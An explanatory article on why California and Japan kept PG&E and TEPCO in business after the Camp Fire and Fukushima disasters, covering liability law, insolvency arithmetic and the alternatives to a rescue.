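# Why California kept PG&amp;E and Japan kept TEPCO in business after their disasters

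## PG&amp;E, TEPCO and the disasters they caused

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) delivers electricity and gas in northern and central California. Its equipment started a series of wildfires in 2017 and 2018, including the deadliest in the state's history. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) supplies electricity to Tokyo and the surrounding region. Three reactors at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant melted down in March 2011. In each case, the damages exceeded what the company was worth. Such a company usually closes or passes to new owners, and the people it harmed collect a fraction of what it owes them. At the end of 2026, PG&E and TEPCO still run the grid in their areas because California and Japan each created a legal and financial arrangement that allowed them to.

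### The two companies

PG&E is an investor-owned utility, a privately owned company with a regulated monopoly on delivering power or gas in its area. It supplies about 16 million people, according to Fortune's *PG&E Officially Files for Bankruptcy Under the Financial Strain of California Wildfires* (2019). TEPCO was also a listed private company in 2011. Its service area is Tokyo and the surrounding Kanto region, the most populous part of Japan. The Fukushima Daiichi plant is outside that area, on the coast more than 200 kilometres to the north, so the people who lived beside it bought their electricity from a different company. Japan has since let rival firms sell electricity to TEPCO's customers, but TEPCO still has a monopoly on the wires.

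A monopoly could charge what it liked, so a regulator sets its prices. In California this is the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also oversees PG&E's safety. In outline, the regulator works out a yearly sum that the utility may collect from its ratepayers, the customers who pay the bills:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

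If a utility spends $1 billion on a new line and the regulator allows a 7 percent return, customers repay the $1 billion over the line's life and also pay investors $70 million in the first year. Inspecting or patching an old line earns no such return. The regulator includes the expected cost of that work in bills, and if the company spends less, its shareholders generally keep the difference until the next price review. Japan set TEPCO's prices on much the same principle before the accident.

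TEPCO was also carrying out government policy. Suzuki's *Creating the “shape of this country”*, the conclusion of an inquiry held ten years after the accident, describes how the Japanese government promoted nuclear power and left private companies to run it, without settling whether the government or the companies would be responsible for a disaster.

### San Bruno, the North Bay and Paradise

PG&E's fatal accidents began before the wildfires. In September 2010 one of its gas transmission pipes exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, and killed eight people. A federal jury later convicted the company. In October 2017 fires burned the wine country north of the city. State investigators cleared PG&E of the deadliest of these North Bay fires but tied its equipment to more than a dozen others.

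The Camp Fire began early on 8 November 2018 in the Feather River canyon, in Butte County. The high-voltage Caribou-Palermo line runs through the canyon on steel towers, and on one tower a C-shaped hook, nearly a century old, held up a live cable. Decades of swinging in the wind had worn the hook through. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that when the hook snapped, the cable swung against the tower and the resulting arc sparked the fire. The vegetation was dry and the wind strong. CAL FIRE (2019), the state's fire agency, concluded that PG&E's transmission lines had caused the fire, and counted 85 civilian deaths, 153,336 acres burned and 18,804 structures destroyed, most of them in the town of Paradise. It also found a second ignition point, where vegetation had touched one of PG&E's distribution lines, but the first fire soon overran the second.

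Safety staff at the CPUC found that no PG&E crew had climbed the tower with the worn hook to inspect it since 2001, which broke the company's own inspection policy, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. PG&E inspected the tower from the air two months before the fire, saw that a component had come loose, and gave itself a year to fix it. After the fire, crews climbed the towers along the line and found 524 problems, 29 of which needed immediate repair. A wider inspection programme then found more than 5,000 hazardous conditions elsewhere on PG&E's network.

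The Butte County prosecutors' account, which KPBS's *Profits Over Safety* (2020) summarises, starts in 1930, when PG&E bought the line from another power company. In 2007 a PG&E engineer asked for $800,000 to replace a section of it and warned that age had made a failure imminent. Managers set aside $200,000, then dropped the work in 2009, though that section may not have included the hook that failed. In December 2012 a tower on the line collapsed and dragged down four more. An engineer recommended inspecting the others, but PG&E did not. The prosecutors found that unqualified workers had rushed PG&E's inspections. They also found that PG&E routinely moved repair money into its capital budget, so that ratepayers rather than shareholders would bear the cost. The pricing formula would lead one to expect this practice.

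PG&E's guilty plea supports the prosecutor's summary, which as an accusation would otherwise deserve some caution. The CPUC's staff had also separately concluded that the lapses on this line reflected a pattern across PG&E's transmission network. PG&E apologised and said it had inspected 730,000 lines and structures since January 2019. The staff's findings also reflect badly on the CPUC, which was responsible for overseeing PG&E's safety during the 17 years in which nobody climbed the tower.

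### The accident at Fukushima Daiichi

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast. Three of the plant's six reactors were running, and all three shut down automatically. Shutdown stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps giving off heat as its radioactive products decay, so electric pumps must keep water moving over it. Japan's parliament, the Diet, later appointed a commission to establish what went wrong. Its report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), gives the sequence of events almost minute by minute.

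The earthquake cut off the plant's supply from the grid. A backup line from a neighbouring utility failed to feed Unit 1 because the sockets did not match. Emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Then the tsunami, which peaked at 15:37, flooded the generators, the seawater pumps and the wiring. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost all power, including the direct-current supply that ran the instruments. Unit 3 lost the last of its power before dawn on 13 March. Workers used flashlights to read manuals that were missing pages.

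By about 18:10 on the first evening, enough water had boiled away in Unit 1 to expose the core, and fuel damage began about forty minutes later. The same happened in Unit 3 on the morning of 13 March and in Unit 2 on the evening of 14 March. Overheated fuel rods react with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded and tore open the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. Unit 4 was shut for inspection, but hydrogen had flowed in from Unit 3 through the ventilation system. On 15 March, damage to Unit 2's containment led to a mass release of radioactive material.

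About 150,000 people left their homes. When the government ordered the first evacuation at 21:23 on 11 March, only a fifth of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident. Some families fled to areas with more radiation than the ones they had left, because the authorities had not given them the monitoring data. Newsday reported that prosecutors in the later criminal case attributed the deaths of 44 elderly patients to the forced evacuation of a hospital and a nursing home. The tsunami killed some 20,000 people along the coast, deaths for which TEPCO bears no responsibility.

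The Diet's commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told operators that they need not plan for a complete loss of power, then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. TEPCO was due to finish checking the plant against new earthquake standards by June 2009, but it moved the deadline to January 2016 on its own, and NISA allowed the delay. According to the commission, TEPCO resisted new rules because it worried that they might interrupt the running of its reactors and weaken its position in lawsuits.

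### What TEPCO had calculated before 2011

TEPCO's own engineers had calculated a wave that large, although the company's main defence is that nobody could have foreseen one. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) gives the successive estimates for the plant, measured from a local sea-level datum. The main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above that datum.

| Date | Basis | Height |
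|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest recorded level, from the 1960 Chile tsunami | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Standard method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.4–5.7 m |
| By June 2008 | Trial: a great historical earthquake, moved to the sea trench off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 m at the water intakes; 15.7 m of flooding beside the main buildings |
| December 2008 | Trial: two models of a tsunami in the year 869 | 7.8–8.9 m |
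| February 2009 | Standard method with newer seabed data | 5.4–6.1 m |
| 11 March 2011 | The actual tsunami | about 13 m |

TEPCO ran the first trial calculation of 2008 because a government research body had warned in 2002 that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. On 31 July 2008 TEPCO's engineers presented the result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. They estimated that an offshore breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. Muto and a colleague decided to have the civil engineers' society study the question and to keep using the standard method in the meantime. TEPCO explained the trial figures to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

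In 2011 a TEPCO spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the company had run the trial voluntarily, under severe assumptions and without a reasonable model of the earthquake that would cause such a wave. TEPCO's report adds that the government's own disaster council had left the Fukushima stretch of the trench out of its planning, and that no official body had predicted an earthquake that would rupture several zones at once, as this one did. Both points are fair, but the same report records that one of the experts TEPCO consulted in 2008 could not rule out a powerful earthquake off Fukushima and thought the safety review should take it into account. Kingston (2012), in *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis*, considers it refuted that the wave was beyond anticipation, and notes that in 2002 whistleblowers exposed falsified repair records at all of TEPCO's nuclear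 plants.

Japan's courts have disagreed. A district court found the 15.7-metre estimate credible and Muto's delay "unforgivable", as The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reported. The Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment and held that the tsunami was not foreseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. The Supreme Court reached the same view in the separate criminal case in March 2025, as The Japan Times (2025) reported. These rulings do not refute the commission's finding, because the judges had to decide whether particular executives should be held responsible for failing to act on an uncertain forecast, whereas the commission examined organisations and attributed the root causes to them rather than to any individual's competence.

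It is also doubtful that a breakwater would have helped. TEPCO estimated that one approved in July 2008 would have been ready in mid-2012, after the accident. Cheaper steps were possible. After September 2001, the United States ordered its nuclear plants to prepare for terrorist attacks, and the commission thought that the same measures might have prevented the accident at Fukushima if NISA had passed them on and TEPCO had adopted them.

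### Who gets paid when a company cannot pay everyone

What happened next depended on rules about debt. Shareholders own a company and receive whatever is left after it has paid everyone else. Bondholders lend it money for a stated time at a stated rate of interest. Secured debt gives the lender a claim on particular property, such as a power station, if the company fails to pay. Creditors without such a claim are unsecured, and they usually include anyone the company has injured.

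A company is insolvent if it cannot pay its debts when they fall due, or if its debts exceed its assets. The second test is hard to apply after a disaster, because nobody knows the size of the largest debt until a court or a settlement sets it.

A hypothetical company has $10 billion in assets. It owes $6 billion in secured debt, $3 billion to unsecured bondholders and $5 billion to the victims of an accident. The secured lenders collect their full $6 billion. That leaves $4 billion for $8 billion of unsecured claims, so unsecured creditors get 50 cents on the dollar, which gives the victims $2.5 billion. The shareholders get nothing. Governments can change this result by altering the order in which creditors are paid or by adding outside money, and much of the dispute over both companies was about which to do.

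In a liquidation, an official sells the assets, pays the creditors in order of rank and closes the company. A reorganisation keeps the company running while it settles its debts under a plan, usually with a court's approval. Creditors may accept less money, later payment or shares in the company. American companies reorganise under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy law. Nationalisation transfers ownership to the state, but does not by itself settle whether the old shareholders receive anything or who pays the existing debts.

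### Timeline to December 2026

- **September 2010:** A PG&E gas pipeline explodes in San Bruno.
- **March 2011:** Three reactors melt down at Fukushima Daiichi.
- **September 2011:** Japan sets up the Facility, the state-backed body that funds TEPCO's compensation payments. In July 2012 it takes a controlling stake in the company.
- **October 2017:** The North Bay fires burn.
- **November 2018:** The Camp Fire destroys most of Paradise.
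- **January 2019:** PG&E files for Chapter 11, listing more than $50 billion in liabilities.
- **July 2019:** California passes AB 1054, the law that creates the Wildfire Fund for claims from later fires.
- **June and July 2020:** PG&E pleads guilty over the Camp Fire and leaves bankruptcy two weeks later.
- **September 2022:** The Mosquito Fire burns 76,788 acres, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Incident Investigation Report* (2025), which lists PG&E as the utility involved.
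- **March 2025:** Japan's Supreme Court upholds the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives.
- **2026:** TEPCO restarts a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the fifteenth to restart in Japan since the 2011 earthquake by the count in *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).
- **August 2026:** A draft of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution SED-13* (2026) proposes to approve a settlement with PG&E over the Mosquito Fire.
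- **November 2026:** TEPCO delays the restart of a second reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after finding a construction problem, as reported by Paraskova (2026), in *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*.
- **4 December 2026:** Nippon.com reports, in *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026), that TEPCO may let outside companies take majority ownership of its non-nuclear business.

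## How the damages came to exceed what the companies were worth

A company usually owes damages for an accident only if the people it harmed can prove it was careless, but PG&E and TEPCO did not have that protection. California's courts make an electric utility pay for property that its equipment burns, however careful it was, and a Japanese statute makes the operator of a nuclear plant pay for all the damage from an accident. Both rules depended on ratepayers in California and the state in Japan to help with a very large bill, but neither rule required them to do so.

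### Inverse condemnation in California

Governments can take private land for a road or a power line if they pay for it. Article I, section 19 of California's constitution extends the duty to pay "just compensation" to property that a public project damages. Normally the government goes to court to take the land. If it damages a house and offers nothing, the owner can sue instead. Lawyers call this inverse condemnation because it reverses the usual roles.

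The property owner does not have to show negligence, or even that anyone could have foreseen the damage. The owner only has to show that the public works were a substantial cause, even if there were other causes, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Denying Rehearing of Decision (D.) 17-11-033* (2018). In 2019 the state's Supreme Court tightened the test by requiring that the damage come from a risk inherent in the design, construction or upkeep of the works. The doctrine covers damaged property, interrupted business, interest and the owner's legal fees. People who were injured or lost relatives must rely on other rules, such as negligence.

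Judges justify the doctrine as a way of spreading costs. If a town's sewer floods one house, it seems unfair for that household to bear the loss when the whole town benefits from the sewer. The town pays, and recovers the money through taxes.

A 1993 fire led a California court to extend the doctrine of inverse condemnation to private utilities like PG&E. Wind broke a line belonging to Southern California Edison, an investor-owned utility. The loose line touched one of higher voltage, and the surge destroyed a lightning arrester three-quarters of a mile away, which dropped hot parts into the brush. A jury awarded Virgil and Alice Barham $400,500 for negligence and related wrongs, but the trial judge rejected their claim for inverse condemnation. The California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *Barham v. Southern Cal. Edison Co* (1999). City-owned utilities had already paid under the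 doctrine for nearly identical fires, and the judges saw no rational basis for treating a private one differently. They applied the doctrine because the line served the public, supplying more than 1,000 households.

Edison tried again after a 2006 accident in which a large bird touched a live wire and a piece of grounded equipment at the same time. The current ran underground and burned Pacific Bell's telephone cables. Edison had installed bird guards, and Pacific Bell had apparently dropped its negligence claim, so the only question was whether Edison was liable without fault. Edison argued that a city can raise taxes to cover a judgment, but a private utility can raise its prices only if the CPUC agrees. In *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. Southern California Edison Co* (2012), the California Court of Appeal replied that the judgment was for $123,841.95 and that Edison had offered no evidence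 that the CPUC would refuse to let it raise prices to cover such a sum.

The judges also declined to ask whether Edison had acted reasonably, the test California uses for flood defences, because a power line creates a danger while a levee protects people from an existing one. Private utilities were now liable without fault for any fire their lines started. In this dispute over burnt telephone cables, the judges had answered the utilities' main objection with a guess about the CPUC.

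### The refusal to San Diego Gas & Electric

The guess was first tested on a large scale after October 2007, when equipment belonging to San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) started three wildfires. More than 2,500 lawsuits followed. SDG&E expected to lose under inverse condemnation, so it settled. Claims and legal fees came to $2.4 billion. Insurance paid $1.1 billion, and a cable company and three contractors paid $824 million. After smaller deductions, SDG&E asked to collect the remaining $379 million from ratepayers, at about $1.67 a month for a typical household over six years.

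In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Denying Application* (2017), issued a few weeks after the North Bay fires, the commissioners refused. They had carried out a prudence review, which decides whether a utility acted reasonably, given what it knew or should have known, and may therefore pass a cost to ratepayers. SDG&E had to prove that it had, and it failed on all three fires:

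- One line faulted three times in three and a half hours on a day of official fire-weather warnings. The third fault started a fire, and SDG&E did not switch the line off for another three hours.
- Another line hung 3.3 feet from a cable company's wire, where the rules required 6 feet.
- A limb fell onto a third line from a fast-growing sycamore that SDG&E had not trimmed for 29 months.

PG&E and Edison joined the case to argue that none of this mattered, because if the courts made utilities pay regardless of fault in order to spread the cost, the CPUC had to let them spread it. SDG&E complained that it was subject to two incompatible standards. The commissioners replied in 2018 that state law allows only "just and reasonable" charges, and that they had no power to set a statute aside just because courts had assumed that utilities could recover their costs.

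The two rules are easier to reconcile than the utilities claimed. The court makes a utility pay homeowners without deciding whether it was at fault. The CPUC then decides that question, and the utility can collect the money from its customers only if it was prudent. Otherwise it bears the cost itself. Investors worried about the delay, since SDG&E waited ten years for its answer, and about the burden of proof. The CPUC requires a utility to prove that it was prudent, whereas the federal regulator that oversees some transmission charges presumes that a utility's costs are prudent unless someone specifically challenges them.

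So the premise no longer held for investors, although the judges did not think it had failed. Credit-rating agencies downgraded California's three largest electric utilities, citing the worsening fires, inverse condemnation and the SDG&E decision, according to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 1054* (2019). Two commissioners who had voted for the refusal, including the CPUC's president, asked the legislature, the governor and the courts to deal with the problem. PG&E's chief executive warned that investors might hesitate just when the state wanted utilities to spend heavily on moving away from fossil fuels, as Insurance Journal (2017) reported.

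PG&E also asked the courts to drop the doctrine. The California Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 14 November 2018, six days after the Camp Fire began. Edison later cited the SDG&E decision in its defense against an avocado farm that had sued over a 2017 fire. In *Simple Avo Paradise Ranch, LLC v. Southern California Edison Company* (2024), the California Court of Appeal held that one refusal by the CPUC did not prove it would refuse again, and that the earlier cases had never assumed a utility could raise its prices at will.

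The legislature gave partial relief in September 2018. Senate Bill 901 required the CPUC to determine the most that a utility could pay for the 2017 fires without harming ratepayers or service, and to let the utility recover anything above that through bonds that ratepayers would repay. The law did not cover fires in 2018, including the Camp Fire. PG&E told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2019) that it expected to wait years for the money even for the 2017 fires. AB 1054 later eased the prudence review, but only for fires that came after it.

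In its bankruptcy filing, PG&E mainly blamed inverse condemnation, according to Insurance Journal's *A Look at PG&E’s Rapid Fall After California Wildfires* (2019). This probably understates PG&E's own fault. The doctrine made the property claims faster and more likely to succeed, but PG&E later pleaded guilty over the Camp Fire, and most of the victims would have had a strong negligence case, as the Barhams did.

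### Japan's Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage

Japan passed its law on compensation for nuclear damage in 1961, before it had a commercial reactor. Morita (2012) goes through the Act article by article in *Rescuing Victims and Rescuing TEPCO*. A plant's operator must pay for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault, with no upper limit. Nobody else is liable, including the reactor's manufacturer. Victims therefore know whom to claim from, and have to prove only their losses and the link to the accident. After Fukushima, those losses included the cost of evacuation and decontamination, lost business, and sales that farmers lost because of false rumours of contamination.

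The Act also requires each operator to have money ready through insurance, an indemnity contract or a deposit. Okumura (2012), in a post on a forum about Japan titled *A couple of reasons why the electricity has kept flowing*, writes that the required amount was ¥120 billion for each plant and that it must go to victims first. That would have covered less than 3 percent of the government's first estimate of the compensation for Fukushima, which was ¥4.5 trillion.

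For the rest, Article 16 provides for state aid where an operator needs it to compensate victims, but sets no amount, form or deadline. Morita reads it as allowing the government to help, not requiring it to, though he thinks public sympathy for the victims made doing nothing politically impossible. In 2011 TEPCO's auditors warned that the company might not be able to continue in business, because nobody could estimate the victims' claims or be certain that the government would provide aid.

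The Act exempts the operator from liability only if the cause was an insurrection or "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". This translation comes from *Why wasn’t TEPCO bankrupted?*, a commentary by CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power. TEPCO argued at first that the exemption could apply, but the government rejected this from the outset.

According to Morita, lawyers generally took the phrase to mean a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, whatever its size. They cited the similar tsunami of 869 and the company's own calculations against TEPCO. Another company's plant at Onagawa, nearer the epicentre, had survived. The government also had a financial reason to refuse the exemption, because Article 17 requires the state to help the victims if it applies. Okumura quotes a magazine report that finance ministry officials were lobbying politicians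 against any cap on TEPCO's liability because they feared the state would have to pay any damages above it.

TEPCO eventually accepted liability and did not raise the exemption against victims in court. Morita suggests that it may have done so in the hope of aid under Article 16. The legal question was closer than the government suggested. The Tokyo High Court's later finding that the tsunami was not foreseeable would have helped TEPCO in 2011.

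About 3,700 victims also sought damages from the state, arguing in four lawsuits that it should have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant after the 2002 earthquake warning. On 17 June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state was not liable. The majority reasoned that TEPCO would have responded to such an order by building a seawall for the predicted wave. The actual tsunami was much larger and came from a wider range of directions, so they concluded that the accident would probably have happened anyway. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented because he thought watertight buildings could have prevented it. The ruling left TEPCO as the only party legally liable, though the state could still choose to pay as a matter of policy.

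### Debts against worth

At the end of March 2011, TEPCO had net assets, meaning assets minus debts, of ¥1.6024 trillion. Its accounts included the cost of shutting down the plant but no damages for the victims, which were estimated at ¥4.5 trillion, nearly three times its net assets. TEPCO valued its assets at what it had paid for them. Morita believes their market value was higher, but he expected the damages to exceed ¥10 trillion and considered the company insolvent either way. TEPCO was also short of cash, with ¥366.5 billion at the end of 2010 and, in the coming financial year, ¥500 billion of bonds to repay and ¥800 billion of fuel to buy. In a bankruptcy, its bondholders would have been paid before the victims.

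It is harder to say whether PG&E was insolvent. When it announced that it planned to file for bankruptcy, insurers had received about $17 billion of claims from the 2017 and 2018 fires. Insurers can recover what they pay from whoever caused the loss, through subrogation claims, so PG&E would face this debt too. PG&E added uninsured property, deaths and injuries, firefighting costs, interest and legal fees, and said that its liability could exceed $30 billion. That figure excluded fines and punitive damages. After the San Bruno explosion, PG&E's penalties of $1.6 billion were nearly three times what it owed the victims.

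PG&E had insurance for only a small part of these damages. *Wildfire-Related Contingencies*, a note in its 2018 accounts, records expected insurance payments of $842 million for the 2017 fires and $1.38 billion for the Camp Fire.

By 14 January 2019, PG&E's stock market value had fallen to $4.2 billion (Los Angeles Times, 2019) because investors expected the debt from the fires. Comparing that value with the $30 billion debt therefore counts the fires twice. NAIC's *As PG&E Intends to Seek Bankruptcy Protection, U.S. Insurer Exposure is Limited* (2019), a note from the association of American insurance regulators, made that comparison. Bloomberg's *PG&E's Shares Crater With Each Passing Day* puts PG&E's peak market value at $35 billion in September 2017, just before the North Bay fires. It also reports an 85 percent fall since 8 November 2018, to $3.6 billion, which implies a value of about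 $24 billion on the eve of the Camp Fire.

The balance sheet is a better guide. PG&E listed $71.4 billion of assets and $51.7 billion of debts when it filed for bankruptcy, a surplus of almost $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *PG&E files for bankruptcy setting stage for major restructuring* (2019). A month later PG&E (2019) raised the amount it had recorded for the fires from $2.5 billion to $14 billion, which it called the lower end of its range. If it had included the full $30 billion, its debts would have exceeded its assets by roughly $8 billion to $10 billion before insurance, though at $15 billion its assets would still have exceeded its debts.

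| | PG&E, January 2019 | TEPCO, March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Early estimate of damages | over $30 billion | ¥4.5 trillion |
| Insurance or required cover | $2.2 billion | ¥120 billion |
| Cover as a share of the estimate | 7% | 3% |
| Net assets before most of the damages | $19.7 billion | ¥1.6 trillion |
| Estimate divided by net assets | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Cash | $1.5 billion | ¥366.5 billion (December 2010) |

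PG&E's insolvency depended on an estimate that no court had tested, but its shortage of money was more certain. Rating agencies had cut its debt to junk status, which made borrowing expensive or impossible, and it missed an interest payment on 15 January.

### The judgment-proof problem

Liability is supposed to make companies careful as well as compensate victims. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why it does this badly when the possible harm is larger than the company. Nobody can make a company pay more than it has, so its owners have little reason to prevent the part of the harm that they could never pay for. In simple form, for a company that must pay regardless of fault:

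company's gain from a precaution = fall in the chance of disaster × (the harm or the company's worth, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a firm worth $20 billion could cause a $100 billion disaster, and spending $0.5 billion would cut the chance of that disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. Society's expected gain is 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is more than the precaution costs. But the firm can lose only $20 billion, so its own expected gain is 1 percent of that, or $0.2 billion, and it does not spend the money. The firm would have to be worth more than $50 billion for the precaution to pay for itself.

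A negligence rule does somewhat better, because a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing if a disaster still happens. The precaution costs $0.5 billion, while a 2 percent chance of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of $0.4 billion, so the firm still does not spend the money. A firm worth more than $25 billion would. California's combination of inverse condemnation and prudence review has much the same effect on a utility, if the utility trusts the CPUC to recognise prudence.

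If ratepayers covered every fire automatically, as the utilities wanted, a utility would gain nothing from taking precautions. PG&E and Edison argued that the CPUC should use penalties for deterrence instead. SDG&E had paid $14.75 million in penalties over the 2007 fires, far less than the $379 million it was trying to recover from ratepayers.

The model fits TEPCO reasonably well. Its engineers had put the cost of a breakwater at tens of billions of yen. If that meant ¥50 billion, and shareholders stood to lose ¥1.6 trillion, the breakwater was worth building for them only if it cut the chance of a disaster by about 3 percentage points. Measured against damages of ¥4.5 trillion, a cut of about 1 point would have been enough. (The comparison assumes that the breakwater would have worked, which is doubtful.)

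The model explains much less about PG&E. Before the fires, its shareholders' stake was worth roughly as much as the victims later claimed in damages. The work on the Caribou-Palermo line that managers dropped in 2009 would have cost $800,000. For a company worth $24 billion, that is a good investment if it cuts the chance of ruin by 1 in 30,000. Managers who skip such work either misunderstand the risk or are responding to more immediate incentives, such as those in the pricing formula.

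Insurance can correct the problem if the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precaution and the cover is close to the size of the harm. Suppose the law made the firm in the example buy $100 billion of cover. If the insurer can check, taking the precaution lowers the fair premium from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the firm spends $0.5 billion to save $1 billion. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way, and the firm has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Neither PG&E nor TEPCO had cover close to the size of the harm.

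A regulator can order precautions in advance, regardless of how much the firm could pay in damages. Morita concludes that limited liability makes safety standards necessary for nuclear operators, and compares the operators to banks. But a regulator has to learn of the danger and then insist on the precaution, and neither NISA nor the CPUC did both. A safety standard also provides no money for victims if it fails. The ¥120 billion of cover for Fukushima Daiichi came to about ¥800,000, or $10,000 at the time, for each person who had to leave home.

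## The alternatives to rescue and why governments rejected them

A government can let a power company fail while keeping its network running. The network consists of wires, stations and the people who run them, while the company's shares and bonds are claims on the money the network earns. A court can cancel the shares and cut the debts while the same crews keep working. So the dispute in both California and Japan was mostly about whose claims would survive, and who would pay the victims if the company could not.

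### Options for an insolvent utility

| Option | The service | Shareholders and lenders | Injured people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidation | Stops unless someone buys the network whole | Lenders collect by rank; shareholders usually get nothing | Share what is left with other unsecured creditors |
| Court reorganisation | Continues | Shareholders usually lose most or all of their stake; lenders may take less | Rank with other unsecured creditors unless someone adds money |
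| Break-up | Continues under several owners | Depends on the sale prices | Depends on which part keeps the debts, and what it is worth |
| Public purchase | Continues under a public or customer-owned body | Receive a price for what they give up | Depends on whether the buyer takes on the debts |
| Survival with state support | Continues | Keep all or part of their claims | Get full payment if the support is large enough |

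Governments can combine these options. A court reorganisation can include a break-up, and a state can take shares in a company it supports. Nobody with influence proposed closing either grid. People who wanted to punish the companies often called for a public takeover, but buying a company at a fair price compensates its shareholders, while a reorganisation can leave them with nothing.

### The case for keeping TEPCO alive

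TEPCO came close to running out of cash within weeks of the meltdowns. Eight financial institutions lent it ¥1.865 trillion in March 2011, without a guarantee and at pre-accident interest rates, according to CNIC. A deputy minister at the industry ministry had reportedly said he would like banks to support the company. The loans gave the government a few months to decide what to do.

According to CNIC, the argument that bankruptcy would delay compensation prevailed. Bankruptcy could also have reduced compensation, because Japanese law ranks power companies' bonds ahead of ordinary debts so that utilities can borrow cheaply. Morita lists TEPCO's creditors in the order they would have collected: ¥0.4 trillion for employees' pensions, then ¥4.4 trillion for bondholders, then ¥8.3 trillion for general creditors, including ¥3.4 trillion of bank loans. The victims would have ranked with the general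 creditors, and shareholders would have come last.

Bankruptcy would also have shown how much the state might have to pay. A reorganised TEPCO would have left its old debts behind. Observers told The Japan Times in October 2013 that the government would then have had to pay whatever victims did not recover from the bankruptcy, as well as for decontamination and dismantling the plant. Taku Yamamoto, who led the ruling party's energy panel, asked who would take over the clean-up and the payments if TEPCO went bankrupt. "It would be tax money," he told Reuters in September 2013 (*Japan ponders Fukushima options, but TEPCO too big to fail*).

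Banks and institutional investors also warned the Japanese government that a default by TEPCO would make it hard for other utilities to borrow. TEPCO had more corporate bonds outstanding than any other company in Japan, according to GEPR's 2012 commentary *What to Do about Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO)*. Many investors had assumed that a power company would never default. An analyst at the rating agency Standard & Poor's told Reuters that the government had an economic incentive to avoid a default.

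TEPCO's workers were also still needed at the plant in the summer of 2011, because the accident was not over. CNIC, which opposes nuclear power, accepts that liquidation might have hindered the clean-up, and for that reason calls the decision to keep TEPCO in business "not unreasonable". It objects, though, that investors who had taken a risk for profit suffered no losses. That is true of the bondholders, but TEPCO's shares, even after more than doubling in 2013, were worth about a quarter of their price before the accident.

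GEPR's commentary draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same concern about workers. It praises the crews who fought the accident and those who repaired three tsunami-damaged thermal power stations by July 2011, and blames TEPCO's management for the company's failures. It argues that the crews' morale would suffer unless new managers took over quickly, through temporary nationalisation and, if necessary, liquidation. The need to keep the crews was a reason to pay them and keep them organised, but not to protect TEPCO's shareholders and lenders.

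### Bankruptcy with a fund for the victims

In 2011, Shigeaki Koga, a former industry ministry official, proposed putting TEPCO through bankruptcy. Taro Kono, a member of parliament for the Liberal Democratic Party, which returned to power in December 2012, objected to spending taxpayers' money "without TEPCO going down". He told Reuters that he seemed to be almost the only person in his party talking about liquidation.

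Morita gives the most complete version of the plan. TEPCO would enter bankruptcy, and its shareholders and creditors would take losses in order of legal priority. A separate fund, with government money, would guarantee what TEPCO owed the victims. A special law would let the fund do this without signing contracts with millions of people. A new, financially sound company would take over the power business and leave the debts with the old one.

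Separating the fund from the company matters because money paid into an insolvent company benefits all its creditors. As a rough illustration, TEPCO's balance sheet for March 2011 lists ¥14.8 trillion of assets. After paying pensions and bonds, the company would have about ¥10 trillion left to cover the damages and ¥8.3 trillion of other debts.

| | Damages of ¥4.5 trillion | Damages of ¥10 trillion |
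|---|---|---|
| Share of their claims that victims and other general creditors recover | 78% | 55% |
| Public money needed to pay only the victims in full | ¥1.0 trillion | ¥4.5 trillion |
| Public money needed to pay every creditor in full | ¥2.8 trillion | ¥8.3 trillion |

These figures assume that TEPCO's assets were worth their book value. They also overstate the saving somewhat, because the general creditors included suppliers, and TEPCO would have had to keep paying those that delivered its fuel. Whatever the exact numbers, a fund for victims costs less than a rescue of the whole company because the other creditors bear part of the loss.

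The same arithmetic weakens the argument about the bond market. Only the pensions ranked ahead of the bondholders, who would have recovered everything unless the assets were worth less than ¥4.8 trillion, about a third of their book value. The company would have had to keep paying for the clean-up, which could have reduced that margin. The banks were much more exposed, because their loans of March 2011, apparently more than half of what TEPCO owed them, ranked no higher than the victims' claims.

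Morita also thinks it fair for lenders to lose money, because a bank can study a power company before lending to it and demand better management or a higher interest rate, while a farmer 40 kilometres from the plant can do neither. He would ideally have put accident victims ahead of all other creditors, but thinks a law doing so would be unconstitutional for an accident that had already happened. He suggests that Japan consider such a law for future accidents.

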